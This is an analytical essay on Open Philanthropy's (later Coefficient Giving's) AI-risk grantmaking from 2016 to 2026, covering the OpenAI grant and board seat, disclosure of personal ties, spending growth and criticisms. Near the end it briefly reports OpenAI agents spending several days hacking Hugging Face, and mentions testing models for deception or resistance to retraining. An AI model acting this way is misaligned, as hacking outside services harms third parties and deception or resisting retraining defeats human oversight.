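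Karnofsky wrote that his staff felt "much better informed" about AI risk and still considered it highly promising. Dewey would continue to work on it full time, and Beckstead, Toner and Karnofsky would spend part of their time on it. He didn't think Open Philanthropy could point to any tangible impact on AI risk yet. That is unsurprising, since the grants were less than a year old and the goals were distant, but other causes already had visible results. In the same review, he credited a criminal justice grantee with a large part in passing an Illinois law that the grantee expected to reduce the state's prison population by about 3,000.

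He also reported that the work on AI had not forced Open Philanthropy to cut or suspend any other top priority, though a shortage of time would affect top priorities last. In its plan for 2016, Open Philanthropy had expected the time that Karnofsky and Beckstead spent on AI to leave less for choosing causes, estimating cost-effectiveness and improving public write-ups. It did spend less time than planned on some of this work in 2016, and it never published a promised summary of what it had learned from the history of philanthropy. Karnofsky didn't attribute this to AI, and separating from GiveWell had also taken more time than expected.

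Karnofsky expected to give each of his four main causes about as much in 2017 as in the year before, though he thought any one of them could go up or down. AI grants rose to about $40 million, of which about $30 million went to OpenAI. The remaining $10 million or so was in line with his expectation.

Open Philanthropy also completed an internal "portfolio review" of its AI grants during 2017, covering their impact, the lessons learned and what to expect from them. Karnofsky said it might publish a summary later. With the two reviews, Open Philanthropy seems to have kept its promise, but outsiders saw only the conclusion that staff time should stay about the same. The public review listed grants, connections and improved knowledge, which are mostly inputs. It gave no count of new researchers or assessment of their quality, although Open Philanthropy had said it would use those two measures.

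Detailed public explanations of grants had stopped being Open Philanthropy's default in September 2016, as its *Why we don’t write in detail about every grant* records. Open Philanthropy wrote one for the OpenAI grant because the grant was so large and unusual.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with a much more ambitious proposal, which became a grant of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) described the grant as the start of a partnership. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research, careful study of the policy problems that AI might cause, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI more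 closely with groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute.

Open Philanthropy had paid CHAI and MIRI to do work that it hoped would be useful. It thought the money for OpenAI would probably do some good too, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" what Open Philanthropy could achieve as a partner. OpenAI was a poor place for a donation by Open Philanthropy's criterion of neglectedness. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, and most of its work went into advancing AI rather than making it safer. The grant also broke with Karnofsky's usual preference for backing good leaders and leaving them alone.

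Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to any industry organisation that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed some of the best researchers. It thought such organisations would probably be essential. They could make safety research respectable and give safety researchers a good place to work, especially if industry overtook universities. If transformative AI looked close, they would also help decide what governments and companies did about it.

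Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. A third company, Vicarious, published too little about its work for Open Philanthropy to tell whether it did. OpenAI's leaders seemed to share Open Philanthropy's values and its concern about the risks, and the two organisations were in the same city.

Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had also disagreed about an important question, how widely to share AI. When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy thought this might be right, but that the opposite might be true if some breakthroughs had to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. OpenAI had since published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and by 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement. It still expected some in future, and considered the different starting points a reason to talk.

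Open Philanthropy knew readers would wonder why OpenAI was getting so much more than anyone else. It wrote that explaining its full thinking wasn't practical, but gave several reasons. It thought work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI came within 20 years, and that in that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group working only on safety. It found it very hard to plan for events more than ten years away, so it preferred being well placed to respond to many situations over committing to one line of research. OpenAI also had other large donors, so Open Philanthropy wouldn't be supplying an uncomfortably high share of its budget, unlike with some smaller grantees.

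The first two are strong reasons to want a voice at OpenAI. They also follow from the May 2016 forecast, since a funder that takes short timelines seriously should care a great deal about the few organisations that might build the technology. But they don't explain the size of the grant, which would give OpenAI nine times as much each year as CHAI. Open Philanthropy didn't say whether a smaller sum would have secured the same seat.

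The seat also gave Karnofsky limited power. OpenAI announced in early 2018 that its board consisted of Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Karnofsky and Sam Altman. Karnofsky could raise concerns, ask for information and vote, but he needed other directors' support to change anything.

### Whether the grant helped to speed up AI

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) noted that OpenAI was already rich. He reasoned that if $30 million wasn't a meaningful amount to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else in return for the seat. He thought the obvious candidate was an endorsement, since Open Philanthropy's material support vouched for OpenAI as a project about safety as well as capability. He also noted that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The others came to about $10 million at the time.

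Another criticism is that the grant helped OpenAI make AI more powerful, leaving everyone less time to prepare. The grant was general support, which can pay for anything, and most of OpenAI's work was research to advance AI. Karnofsky later accepted that faster progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time.

The main reply is that OpenAI didn't need the money. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter rejected the idea that Open Philanthropy had helped to create OpenAI, and said Altman's attitude had been closer to a friendly invitation, with "no worries if not", than to a request from someone who needed a donor.

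If that account is accurate, the $30 million probably did little to speed up AI. But if OpenAI could easily do without the money, Open Philanthropy had no financial leverage over it, and any influence had to come from Karnofsky's vote and his ability to persuade. The reply also makes Hoffman's question harder to answer, because if Altman would have been happy to have Karnofsky involved anyway, it isn't clear why the board seat had to come with the largest grant in the field.

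The endorsement may have mattered more than the money. Open Philanthropy hoped the partnership would make safety research more respectable and improve its career prospects. Anyone who joined OpenAI as a result would be doing safety work at an organisation that was also rapidly developing more capable AI. This could turn out very well if the safety researchers influenced the systems OpenAI built, or badly if their presence mainly reassured people.

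Even a small speed-up in AI development could have outweighed the grant's benefit, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose OpenAI had a 10 per cent chance of building the first transformative AI and that, if it did, Karnofsky's time on the board would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit is 0.01 percentage points. Suppose also that each extra year of preparation lowers the risk by one percentage point. The grant then does more harm than good if it brings transformative AI forward by more than a hundredth of a year, or about four days. Nobody could have measured the board seat's effect on risk or the grant's effect on timing, in 2017 or since.

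The most important missing fact is therefore what Karnofsky achieved on the board. The same commenter wrote that Karnofsky had made room for concerns about safety and governance, and had encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. The commenter added that it is hard to show what any one director changed, and wasn't sure how much anyone could legally share.

Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally each year and more thoroughly at the end of the three years. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did or to its own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and whether the two organisations still agreed on the main risks. These are sensible questions, but a change in Open Philanthropy's own thinking is a very easy test to pass, and it didn't say in advance which changes at OpenAI it was hoping for.

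The decision looks defensible given what Open Philanthropy knew in March 2017. It had identified one of the few organisations that would matter most, years before most people had heard of it. It is much harder to say whether the grant did more good than harm, because that depends on private conversations and on how OpenAI might have developed without the grant.

### The relationships Open Philanthropy disclosed

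When Open Philanthropy made the grant, two of its four technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy published all of this with its explanation of the grant.

None of this shows that the relationships decided the outcome. Amodei and Christiano were among the few strong machine learning researchers working on safety, so any funder interested in safety would have wanted their advice, and any laboratory interested in it would have wanted to hire them. Open Philanthropy listed the existing informal relationships among its reasons to expect good communication with OpenAI.

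They do make its judgement harder to rely on. Open Philanthropy's belief that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two leading candidates rested largely on its technical advisers' views, and half of those advisers worked at one of the two. It didn't say which advisers it had relied on. Outsiders could easily check this belief, and it has held up well. Whether OpenAI's leaders could be trusted with a dangerous technology was a much more personal question. People who work for those leaders know them best, but are also less likely to think badly of them.

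Connections of some kind were common in the AI programme. Five of the ten AI grants from 2016 and 2017 in riceissa's list carried a public disclosure, and these five accounted for 83 per cent of the money, mostly because of OpenAI. Only 4 of the 46 farm animal welfare grants carried one. According to a companion file, also by riceissa (2017), each of the four technical advisers appeared in the disclosures for at least one AI grant, and Dewey, the programme officer, appeared in four.

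Some disclosures covered quite ordinary links. Dewey and Beckstead, for instance, had both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and it would have been strange to hire an AI specialist in 2015 who had no history with any of the groups in the field. CHAI's grant, the second largest, carried no disclosure. This pattern is to be expected in a tiny field, but the field's size also meant that few people could give Open Philanthropy a detached opinion.

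### The end of public disclosure

In August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing these relationships and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It left a few in place where people had already discussed them publicly or where they were important to the basic case for a grant, and the one about OpenAI remained. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that the organisation's views on what was important to share had changed, and that some disclosures seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees unnecessarily.

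The concern about privacy is reasonable, since few people want a funder's website to record whom they live with or are going to marry. But Open Philanthropy could have protected their privacy by writing only that a decision-maker had a close personal tie to someone at the organisation. Readers would still have known when to ask for more evidence.

The remaining safeguard was an internal rule that staff who investigated a grant had to tell the people approving it about any relationship that might be relevant. If in doubt, they were supposed to mention it. Open Philanthropy still didn't ban grants involving such relationships outright, for the reason Karnofsky had given in *Hits-based Giving*.

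This works reasonably well when an investigator has a friend at an organisation and the person approving the grant doesn't. It worked much less well for the OpenAI grant. Karnofsky and Tuna both had to approve every grant, but Karnofsky had the closest ties to OpenAI and was going to take the board seat. That left Tuna's approval as the main internal check. Open Philanthropy also took the useful precaution of discussing the proposal with other organisations, including safety groups and AI laboratories. But it didn't report what they had said, although it had published nine reviews of MIRI's papers to explain a grant one-sixtieth of the size.

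Critics objected more to the new policy than to the original disclosure. One later pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that if Open Philanthropy faced the same situation again, it might not mention the relationships publicly. That is a fair reading of the rule, although Open Philanthropy did reserve the right to disclose a relationship when it thought this would help others learn from its work. But Open Philanthropy decides when that is, and outsiders can't tell whether a grant has no conflicts or only undisclosed ones.

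Open Philanthropy's internal rules later became stricter. By 2025 everyone who investigated grants had to keep a list of their close relationships and financial interests and update it at least once a year. The legal team used these lists to decide which conflicts were serious, and could then require an independent reviewer to evaluate the grant or tell the investigator to withdraw from it. The OpenAI grant most needed an independent reviewer in 2017, someone with no ties to either organisation who could have written down the best case against the partnership before Karnofsky and Tuna approved it.

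## How the early commitments shaped the funder's course, 2018 to 2026

Open Philanthropy recommended about $11 million for work on AI risk in 2016. Ten years later, now named Coefficient Giving, it expected to commit more than $1 billion in a single year. Most of that growth came after 2023. In that year, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, it gave about $46 million, hardly more than in 2017.

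### Spending from year to year

| Year | Spending on AI risk | All giving | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about $11 million | about $110 million, leaving out GiveWell's top charities | about 10% |
| 2022 | at least $72 million | over $650 million | about 11% |
| 2023 | about $46 million | over $750 million | about 6% |
| 2024 | $168 million | roughly $670 million | about 25% |
| 2025 | $351 million | over $1 billion | about a third |
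| 2026 (expected) | over $1 billion | not yet known | not yet known |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. The 2022 figure adds up AI grants in the public database and may miss some. The 2023 figure comes from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which counted grants aimed at reducing risks from advanced AI. The later figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and also cover security and "fieldbuilding", which mostly means training people and supporting the groups that train them. This change in definition probably explains much of the apparent jump between 2023 and 2024. The growth in 2025 was real, because technical research alone went from $46 million to $157 million that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

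The database also counts a multi-year grant in full in the year Open Philanthropy makes it. CHAI's 2021 renewal, for instance, makes funding look too high that year and too low in the next four.

Funding grew much faster than the early trend suggested. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis of 107 grants, fitted a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021. The line rose by about $9 million a year and reached $105 million in 2025, though it explained only 42 per cent of the variation between years. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected $70.4 million for 2025. Funding for technical research alone exceeded both forecasts that year.

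### Fellowships and policy institutes, 2018 to 2021

Open Philanthropy added fellowships to its grants in 2018 with the AI Fellowship, which supported doctoral students in machine learning. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* records about $2.3 million for each of the 2019 and 2020 classes, $1 million for 2021 and $1.84 million for 2022. The fellowship was the most direct application of the 2016 plan, because it funded people who might be useful ten years later.

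In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in Washington, which studies how new technologies affect security and advises American officials. Helen Toner, who had worked on Open Philanthropy's first AI grants, became the center's director of strategy. The grant was almost twice the size of the one to OpenAI and ten times the size of the one that launched CHAI.

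The centre was the kind of policy institution Karnofsky had wanted in 2016, but in 2020 Open Philanthropy still didn't know what such institutions should recommend. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen quote a 2020 post by Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its AI governance grants. He asked whether tighter American and European rules would reduce the risk, or increase it by moving development to countries with lower standards. He was also unsure whether faster progress in AI would help, through economic growth and calmer politics, or leave too little time for safety work. Open Philanthropy therefore had good reason to pay people to study these questions, though a think tank with no agreed goal is very hard to judge.

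In 2019 Open Philanthropy made one of its smallest grants of this period, which may also have been among its best. It gave $250,000 for a summer programme that some students connected with Stanford were running as a side project, to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The programme grew into ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, or MATS, which had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff when it first ran under that name. By 2026 it was running several classes a year of around 100 people each and admitting 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. It reports that over 80 per cent of its former scholars work full time in AI safety and security. Such a selective programme will mostly admit people who were already heading into the field, so some of them would have ended up there without it.

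### The crash of 2022 and the slow recovery

Grants on global catastrophic risks, mainly AI and pandemics, rose more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff making them only doubled in number, so each person handled about three and a half times as much money. In 2022 the AI programme gave $10.7 million to Redwood Research, $13.3 million to a team at MIT studying trends in AI, and $14.5 million to projects on aligning deep learning systems.

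Moskovitz still had a large part of his wealth in Meta, the owner of Facebook, and the assets available to Open Philanthropy fell by about half during 2022. In November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, ending the Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried had set up in February to support similar work. The fund had given roughly $32 million to AI safety work by August.

Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, wrote that Open Philanthropy had predicted, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that the Future Fund would eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. The fund's collapse more than halved the money Open Philanthropy expected the field to have. By default, Open Philanthropy assumes that the benefit of funding a field grows with the logarithm of total spending, which means that halving the total doubles the value of the next dollar. Open Philanthropy's own assets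 had also fallen, which was a reason to set a higher standard for every grant, but the loss of the other funder was a reason to spend more on AI and pandemics.

Open Philanthropy paused new commitments on catastrophic risks. It lifted the pause early in 2023 but kept a higher standard for funding than before the crash. It aimed to roughly double its spending on these risks over the next few years if it could find enough good grants. In 2023 it mostly focused on hiring.

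Technical research fared worst. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed those grants, decided in 2024 to concentrate on tracking AI's capabilities and planning for advanced AI to arrive early. Open Philanthropy looked for a senior outside replacement with long experience in technical safety but did not find one. Peter Favaloro took over late that year. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that technical spending had been too slow and that Open Philanthropy was "now playing catchup".

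### Open calls and the growth of 2025 and 2026

Open calls for proposals were one way for Open Philanthropy to spend faster with few senior specialists. In 2024 it spent about $25 million on tests of what AI agents can do and opened a call for proposals on AI governance. In early 2025 it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research, expecting to give at least $40 million. The technical team made more than 200 grants that year, using a quicker approval process.

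In November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. It said in a press release that the new name marked its change from serving one couple to advising many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15 per cent of the money in 2024 and gave more than $200 million in 2025. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of the outside money had gone to global health, so the AI programme probably still depended mainly on Tuna and Moskovitz.

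In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because his staff might put more effort into starting organisations that could grow later. But Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, compared with about $450 million in total over the first ten years, according to its 2025 programme page.

The grants became much larger. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, and recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. It also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field. Its other programmes also addressed AI. In June it invited proposals on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, with $10 million to $30 million available, according to Arizona State University's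 *Funding Opportunity* (2026).

### What became of the 2016 commitments

Open Philanthropy kept supporting academic centres. It renewed CHAI's grant in 2021, and in 2025 Berger and Oehlsen still listed such centres among the work they valued. But the centres lost their leading place to independent organisations such as Resolution, Redwood and Epoch. This shift follows from the change in expected dates for advanced AI, since a doctorate that starts in 2026 may finish after the most important decisions. It also reflects the cost of the research. Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to ask for bigger budgets for computing power and for salaries that compete with those at AI companies.

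The funder supported almost no theory outside machine learning after its last general grant to MIRI in 2020, but it has since returned to mathematics. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The grant reopens the 2016 review's question of whether Agent Foundations research had produced little because the problems were wrong or because too few strong mathematicians had tried them. It doesn't show that Agent Foundations was right, because mathematicians can also study the neural networks that people actually build.

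The small circle of technical advisers gave way to a staff. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 comparison of grantmakers, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety team at about 70 people. Despite the larger staff, fewer people check each decision. In 2016 both Tuna and Karnofsky had to approve every grant. A typical grant on catastrophic risks now needs active approval from one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation. Karnofsky would probably have liked this, since he thought committees rarely choose extraordinary projects. Relying on so few people works less well for a grant of $160 million than for one of $100,000, and it is unclear from the published account whether the largest grants go through extra checks.

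The funder moved from wariness of regulation to qualified support. Berger and Oehlsen write that governments have a crucial role and should use some of their powers now. Their examples of valuable work include proposals to make large AI developers adopt certain safety practices, including a California law, SB 53. They remain sceptical of rules that target smaller harms. Karnofsky had feared that alarm would bring bad laws early, and this worry has partly come true, though in a form he did not describe. In 2024 the governor of California vetoed a safety bill, Congress passed nothing of importance on AI, and an organised lobby against safety rules appeared. Berger wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped, and noted that the first version of the California bill had drawn some thoughtful opponents.

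Karnofsky said in 2016 that staff time was scarcer than money, and Coefficient Giving still called staff time the main limit on its impact in 2026. In 2016 senior staff spent a year looking for good grants, and Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda alone. The staff of 2026 save time by investigating less and giving more at once. By the Bulletin's numbers, they would each commit about $14 million in a year, so another 100-hour review of a $500,000 grant would be a poor use of their time.

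Open Philanthropy largely stopped publishing detailed reasoning about individual grants. It still publishes annual reviews, and some are candid about mistakes. But in 2025 Berger said it might close its grants database, which nearly duplicated Good Ventures' own and generally left out money from other donors. The Bulletin had to work from public grants and couldn't say how much Coefficient Giving had given privately. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* has a single sentence on the $160 million for Resolution, and nothing like the MIRI reviews of 2016.

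### Where the people went

According to Open Philanthropy, its two main scientific advisers in 2015 were Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese technology company Baidu, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford. Amodei and Chris Olah left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic in 2021. Amodei went on to run Anthropic, which became one of the world's leading AI companies. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley and then co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI models.

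Paul Christiano also left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which began with theoretical research. Its evaluation team later became METR. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave the Alignment Research Center about $1.5 million and gave Steinhardt $100,000 for alignment research.

These careers are some evidence that Open Philanthropy chose its advisers well. All four went on to do important work, two of them by building institutions that test AI systems from outside. But in doing so the advisers lost their independence. By 2022 two led a company whose success depended on what governments and the public thought of AI risk, and the other two were receiving grants from the organisation they had advised. A funder in a tiny field should expect this and needs to keep finding new advisers. Open Philanthropy's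 failed search for a senior technical hire in 2024 suggests that it hadn't found enough.

Daniel Dewey left Open Philanthropy and received $175,000 in 2022 for his own alignment projects. Nick Beckstead left to run the FTX Future Fund, so Open Philanthropy's prediction about the Future Fund's billions concerned a fund run by one of its own former programme officers. Knowing him well did not help it judge whether the money was real. Beckstead resigned with his whole team when FTX collapsed, and later led the Secure AI Project, which works on AI legislation.

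Karnofsky moved from choosing grants to working on the problem himself. In early 2023 he took three months' leave to study safety standards that might stop laboratories from deploying dangerous systems (Open Philanthropy, 2023). That July he handed over the organisation to Alexander Berger, with whom he had run it since 2021 (Karnofsky, 2023). He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, worked at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and joined Anthropic early in 2025.

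Berger had spent most of his career on global health, farm animals and American policy. He had been glad that colleagues worked on AI but doubted it was as important or tractable as they thought. Each year he half expected progress to slow, but it didn't. In March 2026 he wrote that people who had expected advanced AI soon had been much more accurate than he had.

Three of the funder's most experienced thinkers on AI strategy left in 2025. Tom Davidson went to Forethought, Cotra to METR, and Joe Carlsmith to Anthropic. Berger took it as a good sign that other organisations could now employ such people, several of them with Coefficient Giving's support. He also admitted a growing need for researchers who could turn general ideas about AI into grant plans, and said he might rebuild the team. Open Philanthropy had done this thinking itself in 2016, before it spent much money, but ten years later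 it had fewer staff to do it while spending far more.

### The end of the OpenAI seat and the ties to Anthropic

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. By then his wife, Daniela Amodei, had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, a competitor, with her brother and several colleagues. She was Anthropic's president, so staying on OpenAI's board would have given him a conflict of interest. The three-year, $30 million grant had also run out. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the fuller review it had planned for that point, so the public still can't tell what the grant achieved.

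Toner joined OpenAI's board later in 2021. She had come to the subject through Open Philanthropy's grants but did not hold the seat on its behalf. In November 2023 she and three other directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to resign, Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board. In its 2017 bet on OpenAI, Open Philanthropy had hoped for influence through one vote among several, but even a majority of the board couldn't hold out against the company's employees and investors.

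Anthropic never received a grant from Open Philanthropy, but its personal and financial links to the funder were closer than OpenAI's. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Muehlhauser sat on its board while running Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, and stepped down in May 2024 to concentrate on the grants.

The funder has handled its ties to Anthropic in three main ways. By 2025 it had stricter internal rules on conflicts of interest, which cover these ties like any others. Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board, which ended the most awkward overlap. In early 2025 Tuna and Moskovitz moved Anthropic shares worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle so that they would not profit personally from them.

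The last step reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because the charity has more to give away if Anthropic does well. Suppose a grantee proposes a law that would probably cut Anthropic's value by a tenth. A $500 million holding would lose $50 million, more than Coefficient Giving's technical team spent in 2024. That loss could matter even to staff who aren't greedy, because they believe their grants do a great deal of good. Selling the shares would remove the problem, but it would also give up any further gains that could pay for safety work.

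The conflict may grow. Berger expects the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy, and Coefficient Giving is expanding partly to help the field use that money well. Many of the new donors will presumably have become rich from AI companies, and an organisation that advises them will have to tell some of them that their employer contributes to the danger.

### Why spending grew when it did

Open Philanthropy had an AI programme to expand because of its 2016 decision. When the money came, Redwood, Epoch and MATS already existed, partly because of Open Philanthropy's earlier grants. Berger estimated in 2024 that the number of good opportunities on catastrophic risks had been growing by around 50 per cent a year, because more people were working on them. Three years at that rate would multiply the opportunities by about 3.4, roughly half the sevenfold rise in grants between 2019 and 2022.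 A lower standard for grants probably explains part of the rest, since Berger says the Future Fund's commitments had made money look plentiful.

The donors' wealth limited how much the funder could spend. It forced the pause in 2022, and Good Ventures' wish to give faster made the growth of 2026 possible. But greater wealth should raise spending on every cause, and in 2025 AI spending grew faster than total giving. It rose from $168 million to $351 million, whereas growth in line with total giving would have taken it to about $252 million. So a little under half of the increase matches the general growth, and the rest was a shift towards AI.

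Coefficient Giving attributes that shift to progress in AI. It cites new capabilities, the spread of AI agents that write software, and the rapidly rising revenue of AI companies. Better systems also made research more productive, because scientists could test real models for deception or resistance to retraining, which they could only reason about in 2016. This explanation fits the growth after 2024 very well but fits the two years before it badly, because spending on technical research stayed low until 2025 even though ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 four months later.

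Staffing best explains the delay. Berger blamed it on the difficulty of hiring senior people and on disappointment with earlier technical grants, and he didn't mention a shortage of money. Technical spending more than tripled in the first full year after Favaloro took over. Emily Oehlsen, the president, also took charge of all AI grants that March. The new managers arrived just as AI agents were becoming useful, so nobody can cleanly separate the two effects. Still, the organisation had hardly acted the year before, when it had the same donors and much the same public evidence.

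If this is right, Karnofsky's 2016 forecast had less practical effect than it seemed to. Open Philanthropy acted on it by starting early, but it didn't build an organisation that could speed up when transformative AI began to look more likely.

### The charge that it spent too slowly

Berger's own admission makes this the best supported of the criticisms. He later put technical grants for 2024 at about $50 million, with about half for benchmarks. That would mean other technical funding had fallen by closer to 45 per cent since 2022, a remarkable cut while AI was advancing so fast. An outside count of the grants database in 2024 had overstated the fall, putting it at about 80 per cent. It found only $28 million of technical grants for that year, 68 per cent of them for tests and benchmarks.

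One of Berger's two reasons is a fair defence. If earlier technical grants had achieved little, it made sense to wait until researchers had better systems to study, and money spent in 2023 might have gone to research that soon became obsolete. His other reason is weaker, because Open Philanthropy had known since 2016 that staff time was the bottleneck. It had also recognised early that protecting AI models from theft was important, but for several years it had no dedicated person in charge of that work.

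Berger found a similar fault in Open Philanthropy's approach to lead poisoning. The organisation had been considering the cause since 2019 and commissioned a report that came out in 2021, but it took another two and a half years to begin serious work. Each postponement looked reasonable on its own. This suggests that the delay over AI came partly from a general habit of waiting for more information, rather than from a mistaken view of AI. *Hits-based Giving* had warned against insisting on strong evidence, but the organisation seems to have found this principle easier to apply to grants than to its own hiring.

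The people who regret spending too little in 2023 now approve very large grants within weeks, and they will not know until later whether they have overcorrected.

### The charge of concentration

The Bulletin's estimates for 11 funders add up to about $550 million for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving supplied $400 million, or 72 per cent. That share is approximate, because Coefficient Giving's own figure is $351 million and some of the money is counted twice. Longview Philanthropy came next with $60 million, so a young organisation that Coefficient Giving turned down had few other funders to ask for millions of dollars.

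In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by many leading researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Open Philanthropy later listed the statement among the important developments it had helped to fund. Yet in October 2023 it gave the centre a final $1,866,559, an "exit grant" to cover about a year of work, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. A year's notice is considerate, no grantee has a right to permanent support, and the centre survived, but other organisations will have noticed that a prominent success did not guarantee renewal.

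Berger and Oehlsen reply that they deliberately fund people who disagree with them and with each other. Two groups they supported reached opposing conclusions about whether language models help people to make biological weapons. Open Philanthropy also ran a contest for essays that might change its mind about AI risk, and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged its thinking. Few funders pay for criticism of their own premises, and these examples are a good answer to the charge that grantees must share the funder's opinions. But funding critics doesn't help an organisation whose approach the funder's staff consider a waste of money, and MIRI was in roughly that position after 2020.

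More donors would make the field's funding less concentrated. The Bulletin expects Longview to move about $350 million in 2026 and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, to give about $250 million. On those figures, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to about 56 per cent even as its own spending more than doubled. But the OpenAI Foundation depends on the value of an AI company even more directly than Coefficient Giving does, so the field might not become much more independent of AI companies.

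### The charge of closeness to AI companies

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics said the funder's links to OpenAI and Anthropic gave it a conflict of interest. They feared that strict licensing, which some of its grantees favoured, would protect the leading companies from competitors. They also thought talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

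In response to such coverage, Berger wrote that it was good for people to ask hard questions about incentives, including the funder's. He pointed again to disagreement among the grantees and said he wanted more funders to join in. His reply was gracious but didn't address the specific links. The timing is a better defence. Karnofsky and his advisers were worried about AI risk years before any of them had a stake in an AI company, so the money can't have caused the worry. It could still affect what they do about it, for example by making them more willing to believe that a careful company should stay at the frontier.

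The grants are a more direct test of whether closeness to the companies softened Coefficient Giving, and they suggest it did not. The funder greatly increased its support for Redwood, whose chief scientist helped to investigate an embarrassing incident for OpenAI, in which its agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In 2026 it also launched Project Tailwind to find founders for new safety organisations, and said that many of the best candidates worked at the leading AI companies and might do more good by leaving. Berger says some of the people he tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year on those companies' safety teams. Open Philanthropy had hoped in 2017 that its partnership with OpenAI would make such jobs attractive, and by 2026 it was considering higher pay to compete with them.
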